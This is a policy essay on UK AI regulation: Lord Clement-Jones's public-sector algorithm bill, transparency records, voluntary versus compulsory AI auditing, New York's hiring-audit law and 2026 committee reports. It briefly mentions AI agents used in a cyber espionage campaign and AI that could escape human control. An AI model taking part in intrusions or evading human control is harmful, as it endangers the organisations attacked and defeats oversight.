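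He also preferred a duty on public bodies to have due regard to the white paper's five principles. Clement-Jones's February amendment had contained a very similar duty, but it made an assessment a compulsory part of complying. Without the assessment, the council could say it had thought about fairness, and the applicant would have little to check.

Clement-Jones did not answer these drafting points in detail. He said he looked forward to debating definitions in committee, but nobody tabled amendments and the Lords skipped that stage in January 2025. When the Earl of Effingham repeated Camrose's criticisms at third reading, Clement-Jones promised to dispute them "in due course". The Lords then passed the bill unamended.

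Baroness Lane-Fox of Soho, who chaired the government's digital centre design panel, sympathised with the bill but said she understood that Canada's attempt at something similar had been "very heavy and difficult", taking a lot of money and training. Clement-Jones replied that his bill was based on the Canadian directive, which was well under way and "perfectly practical". Neither gave figures for cost or compliance. They could both be right, since a government can manage a difficult task if it pays for enough trained people, but a small council may not be able to.

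Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is a better model for his method than his own bill. It uses a questionnaire to place each federal system at one of four impact levels, with stricter requirements at higher levels. Adding such levels to his bill would have answered much of the complaint about paperwork. However, the directive is an internal government policy, not an Act of Parliament, so it supports his view that public bodies can do impact assessments more strongly than his view that they need a statute to make them do so.

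### Do the existing rules already do the job?

Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, the minister, expressed "reservations" about the bill. She said the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), the government's template for publishing details of algorithmic tools, was already mandatory for departments and overlapped considerably with an impact assessment. In January 2025 she wrote to Camrose that the policy was "sufficient" to deliver meaningful transparency (Jones, 2025, *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill*).

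Clement-Jones could reasonably call progress "glacial" at the time of the debate, when he counted nine published records about three years after the standard first appeared. The number then rose quickly, to 59 by May 2025, according to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). Tesseract's independent research project, *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, has since collected 136 records from 73 public bodies. By the end of 2025, departments had published records for all the relevant tools they had identified as of that March, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*. This excludes arm's-length bodies such as regulators and executive agencies. The minister was right that the government could get departments to publish without a new law.

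But the policy doesn't bind councils, which were responsible for the 540,000 fraud scores. At third reading, Clement-Jones correctly said that the standard left out local authorities and police forces. Lord Leong, speaking for the government, included local authorities in his description of the mandatory scheme, but according to a later written answer on Parallel Parliament, it covers central departments and relevant arm's-length bodies and is only "recommended as best practice" elsewhere. Some councils do take part. Camden, for example, has published a record of the software it uses to identify tenants falling behind on rent, but a council can decline to publish a record of its fraud scoring.

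An ATRS record is also a weaker check than the assessment he proposed. It has a field for risks and how the authority has reduced them, but Clement-Jones noted that the standard doesn't require an impact assessment or human oversight, and doesn't prohibit systems that nobody can scrutinise.

The minister also argued that data protection law already gives people the right to learn about an automated decision, challenge it and ask for a human to intervene. These rights now appear in Article 22C of the UK GDPR, which has applied since 5 February 2026, but they cover only significant decisions that rely solely on automated processing. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that this excludes decisions with meaningful human involvement, even when AI strongly influences the result. The applicant therefore doesn't get the Article 22C safeguards if the council's officer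 genuinely considers each flagged application. If the officer just clicks "agree", she should get them, but she would struggle to prove what the officer did without the kind of logs that clause 7 would require.

The council may also have to complete a data protection impact assessment, because scoring people for fraud is likely to be high-risk. That assessment could cover much of what his proposals would require, which is the government's best argument against them. But data protection law doesn't generally require the council to publish the assessment or to have outsiders test the software's accuracy.

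Huq argues that the courts could fill part of the gap. Officials have a long-standing common law duty to make reasonable inquiries before they decide, and he thinks this should include asking whether an AI system is suitable and reliable. However, courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made. The applicant would also have to find out about the fraud score and bring a case after the council had treated her unfairly. Clement-Jones's bill would have required the council to check the system beforehand.

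In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, took a position closer to his than to the minister's. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found the existing law "patchy and confused" and called for an AI bill, a new regulator and strong sanctions. The committee also wanted to stop developers from passing liability on to the organisations that use their systems. These recommendations go well beyond the 2024 bill, which would have put most of the work on the council.

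## Would he rely on voluntary standards and private auditors?

Lord Clement-Jones has complained that British firms have no duty to follow AI standards, but he has also said that common standards would be a great achievement even without such a duty. The table lists his main statements by date. Two come from Lords speeches, recorded in *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* and *AI Systems* (2026).

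| Date | What he said | What he was discussing |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Firms would have "no obligation to adopt" standards | The British white paper |
| July 2023 | Countries should put standards in place "whether or not it's obligatory" | A quick step for Europe and America |
| March 2024 | Common standards would help business whatever the level of obligation in each country | Selling AI across borders |
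| January 2026 | "Voluntary approaches are failing", so Britain needs binding legislation | The risks of advanced AI |
| June 2026 | Voluntary commitments have "clearly failed", so Britain should perhaps champion binding international obligations | Global governance |

He was mostly answering different questions. The April 2023 complaint, in PoliticsHome, was about what British law should require. Three months later CXOTalk asked him why technologists wanted governments to regulate them. He opposed the pause in development that many of them had called for, but suggested that governments could move fairly quickly to "at least standards". In the same interview he called himself a believer in proportionate regulation. In his 2024 speech he asked for both British regulation and international standards. He has wanted binding rules in Britain since at least May 2022.

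His view of international rules changed. In 2023 and 2024 he was content for countries to give a shared standard different legal weight. By January 2026 he had signed the AI Red Lines initiative, a public appeal launched in September 2025 that urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international limits that AI must never cross. Such limits need somebody with the power to enforce them, which common tests and paperwork can't provide.

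In his January speech, Clement-Jones made a better case that AI is dangerous than that voluntary measures are failing. He began with a cyber espionage campaign in which AI agents ran code to break into organisations. But Anthropic, which developed the AI, detected the campaign itself and disclosed it though no British law required it to. He then proposed ISO standards as "a good basis" for binding legislation, to be applied "where appropriate". This would work for record-keeping and testing, but less well for the most powerful models, because a management standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company set its own objectives and doesn't define how dangerous a model must be before training has to stop.

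In June he asked when Britain would ratify the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which it had signed nearly two years earlier. According to Westminster Brief, Baroness Lloyd gave no date but replied that the convention creates no new human rights obligations and that countries may implement it through sector-led regulation. If she is right, Britain could ratify it without requiring any company to hire an auditor.

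Clement-Jones also wants people outside government to do some of the checking. He told CXOTalk that under Britain's online safety regime, platforms would mostly report on their own risks, and the regulator would look inside an algorithm only in extreme cases. Researchers with access to the platforms would provide some independent validation. He approvingly called this "not a very heavy hand". His 2024 bill would similarly have used independent outsiders to scrutinise public bodies' systems. He would therefore rely on private auditors, but he wants the law to create the demand for them.

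### Who pays the auditor, and who checks the auditor?

Suppose a retailer asks the Leeds company for an independent opinion on the company's recruitment software. The company will usually choose the assessor, pay the fee and negotiate what the assessor may see. If it dislikes the opinion, it can hire another assessor next year. Honest assessors have reputations to protect, but they also need repeat business.

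The value of an assessor's opinion depends largely on what she can access. An assessor who sees only documents can confirm that the company ran a bias test. With access to the software, she can submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. If she also has past applicants' records, she can recalculate the shortlisting rates for men and women. Each step costs more and exposes more trade secrets or personal data. Burges Salmon's *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap*, a law firm's summary of government policy, warns that companies without clear guidance may err on the side of withholding information.

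The problem also affects the largest developers. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), a transcript he published, the Labour MP Liam Byrne told the Prime Minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe. A company may have good security reasons for a redaction, but readers can't judge those reasons if the company alone decides what to remove.

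Anyone can sell AI audits in Britain without a licence. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements only for bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. Together, the two standards require a certifier to use people who understand both AI and auditing, to allow enough time for the work, and to stay impartial. For example, a certifier can't write the Leeds company's procedures as a consultant and then certify them. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service can check that the certifier follows these rules.

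However, ISO/IEC 42006 doesn't cover a consultant who tests whether the software is fair to women, and it doesn't change who pays. *Standardising AI Webinar* (2025), a summary by the DRCF, a forum of British digital regulators, described accreditation for AI as still in its early stages. Assurers interviewed for the forum's earlier research wanted a more standardised approach to assessing AI systems. Without one, assessors could disagree about whether the Leeds company passes.

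### The government's plan for an assurance profession

Ministers chose to improve Britain's AI assurance market without requiring anyone to use it. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025 by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), counted 524 companies in the market and valued their 2024 output at £1.01 billion. It said output could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if Britain removed the barriers to widespread AI adoption. That would require growth of about 30% a year for 11 years, so the figure is better read as an ambition than a forecast.

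The figure of 524 companies is also a generous count of the available auditors. The department's earlier market study, *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), identified only 84 as AI assurance specialists. The rest included AI developers and large consultancies that offer assurance among many other services.

The roadmap identified four obstacles: customers can't easily judge the quality of assurance, too few people have the skills, assessors struggle to get information, and the field has few forums for joint research. DSIT considered certifying individual professionals, certifying assurance methods and accrediting the firms that provide them. It decided to begin with the professionals because the standards needed for the other two were still immature. This order is sensible, but customers will be able to check an assessor's qualifications before anyone has agreed on what the assessor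 should measure.

In June 2026 the government launched a consortium to do the work, led by BCS, the professional body for IT. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) says the consortium will spend its first year writing a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills that assurers need. It will also map the information that developers should give assurers. techUK leads the consortium's industry advisory group, so companies that build and buy AI will help decide how much their assessors see. Their practical knowledge is useful, but the consortium will also need people with no stake in that decision to argue for wider access. techUK's *One year on* reports that by the roadmap's first anniversary, work on all three was under way and the National Physical Laboratory was leading a new Centre for AI Measurement.

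Clement-Jones does not appear to have commented publicly on the roadmap or the consortium. In January 2026 the minister, Lord Leong, praised the roadmap in reply to a speech by Clement-Jones. Clement-Jones interrupted soon afterwards, but asked instead whether regulating AI only where people use it gave "a free pass to general AI developers". Leong answered that AI has several layers, including infrastructure, data and models, and that the government was still working out which to regulate.

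He has said more about the checks that companies should make themselves. Chng quotes questions for boards from Clement-Jones's 2024 book, including who is accountable at board level, how often directors discuss ethics and technology, and how much risk the business will accept. *AI Governance in the Boardroom* (2025), a set of checklists for directors from the Institute of Directors, uses extracts from his 2021 chapter. At the Leeds company, a named director could order staff to give an assessor the applicants' records, which a junior manager might refuse to hand over. But the questions only help if directors understand the answers. In his January speech, Clement-Jones cited an engineering institution's finding that 46% of senior management don't understand AI.

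### The argument for leaving it to the market

Supporters of a voluntary market argue that trust is commercially valuable because a bank or hospital will buy an AI product with more confidence if it can get a credible opinion on it, and suppliers will pay for that opinion to win the sale. Leong told the Lords that "trust is what turns safety into growth". BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* describes the consortium's aim of a globally respected profession that enables innovation while protecting people.

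They also worry that a law would lock in the wrong test. The DRCF summary notes that British regulators can already recognise formal standards as a way to comply with the law, but that it is hard to name specific standards in legislation when the technology changes quickly. If Parliament had prescribed a bias test for recruitment software in 2020, the test would probably have suited simple scoring models and missed many of the problems with language models that read whole CVs. A voluntary scheme can change its methods without waiting for Parliament.

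This is a good argument against writing test methods into an Act, but a much weaker one against requiring a test, because the Act could impose the duty and leave the method to a standard or code that a regulator updates.

The market argument also depends on buyers caring about harm to the people the software affects. A retailer buying recruitment software wants it to find good staff cheaply. It may also worry about discrimination claims, but rejected applicants rarely know enough to bring one, and they have no say in which software the retailer buys. The supplier with the most biased product has the least reason to volunteer for an audit. Clement-Jones is right that advisory powers can't reach that supplier, but a statutory duty would.

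### What happened when New York made audits compulsory

New York City has tested a version of the idea. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer may not use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for race and sex bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants, but it doesn't have to stop using the tool if the results show bias.

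In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for these documents at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule of thumb.

The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some won't have used automated tools, and the city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrides a human conclusion. An employer can decide for itself that its recruiters use the score as just one consideration, and outsiders can't tell whether that is true. The published ratios may therefore look good because employers with worse results decided that the law didn't apply to them.

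Groves, Metcalf, Kennedy and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and suppliers, and people disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Sixteen interviews can't show how common these problems are, but the difficulty getting data matches the access problem that the British roadmap identified.

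The city also enforced the law weakly. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), New York's State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. The city's helpline misrouted three quarters of the test calls that the Comptroller's auditors made about hiring tools. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases when they reviewed the same companies.

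New York shows that a compulsory audit may achieve very little, as supporters of voluntary schemes can fairly point out. The main faults there were a definition that let employers exempt themselves and a regulator that waited for complaints from people who didn't know software had scored them. Both faults are worse in a voluntary scheme, since every employer is exempt and nobody enforces anything. Clement-Jones's 2024 bill avoided the first fault by covering any tool that assists a decision, but it was vulnerable to the second because it named no regulator.

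Evidence from outside AI suggests that how auditors are paid matters too. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where the law required pollution audits. Normally, each plant chose and paid its auditor, and auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. Auditors in that group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then cut their pollution.

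Pollution is easier to measure than unfairness, so an AI scheme might not do as well. Still, the experiment supports an addition to the proposals in Clement-Jones's speeches and bills, which would make more organisations buy audits but largely let them choose their own auditors. A regulator could instead collect a fee from the Leeds company and its competitors and assign the auditors itself.

### Two committees ask for statutory powers

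Two parliamentary committees supported statutory duties in late 2026. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed a single, independent regulator with power to set codes of practice and punish wrongdoing, according to its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). Everyone in the supply chain would have to exercise due diligence, with stricter duties for riskier systems. The committee notes that British regulators currently have no power to test AI systems before release, and that developers deal with the AI Security Institute voluntarily.

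In 2023, Clement-Jones complained about the lack of a lead regulator. The committee's graded duties closely resemble his risk-based approach. These duties would also cover developers, which would answer his objection about the free pass. The committee shared his view of detailed rules, preferring broad principles in the Act and codes that a regulator can update, as Rijo (2026) explains in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. It also wanted the bill to give full effect to the Council of Europe convention that he raised in June.

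The committee went further than he had in his bills. It proposed requiring approval for high-risk systems before anyone could supply or deploy them, whereas his 2024 bill let a public body assess its own system and proceed. It also proposed banning the development of very powerful AI that risks widespread and very serious harm, including by escaping human control. This ban is close to the purpose of the Red Lines initiative.

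The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, concentrated on the most advanced models. It identified ten gaps in Britain's framework, including the lack of independent verification of developers' safety claims, statutory access to models, and any power to restrict or halt their deployment. The committee praised the AI Security Institute but stressed that it isn't a regulator. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, or that a company will act when the institute thinks the model is less safe than the company does.

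This is a more precise version of Clement-Jones's complaint that voluntary commitments have failed. It also shows why an audit alone wouldn't be enough for such models, since an auditor can report that a model is dangerous but somebody else needs the authority to stop its release. The committee recommended a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, among other measures. It also thought Britain could become a world leader in exporting AI assurance, so it evidently saw no conflict between a growing private market and compulsory safeguards.

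The government has sent mixed signals. In a letter to Byrne, who chairs the business committee, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, set out four principles for international talks on AI. One was independent verification, in which outside experts, possibly based inside AI companies, would check how developers manage risks. Byrne welcomed the principles and said they echoed his committee's report. But Burnham called them the start of a conversation, and he didn't say whether verification would be compulsory or who would pay for it.

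A week later the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, opposed a dedicated AI law. He argued that Britain could lose access to advanced models from overseas if it imposed restrictions alone, according to International Business Times UK's *UK Business Secretary Opposes Calls for New AI Law* (2026). The risk is real for frontier models, because most of their developers are in America or China and could release them in Britain later or not at all. But it is a poor reason to exempt a British supplier of recruitment software, or a council that scores benefit claimants, from such a law.

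Even for frontier models, American developments weaken his argument. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes that Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. If Britain accepted those audits where they met its own criteria, a British audit duty would add much less cost. Clement-Jones has long expected common standards to bring this kind of saving.
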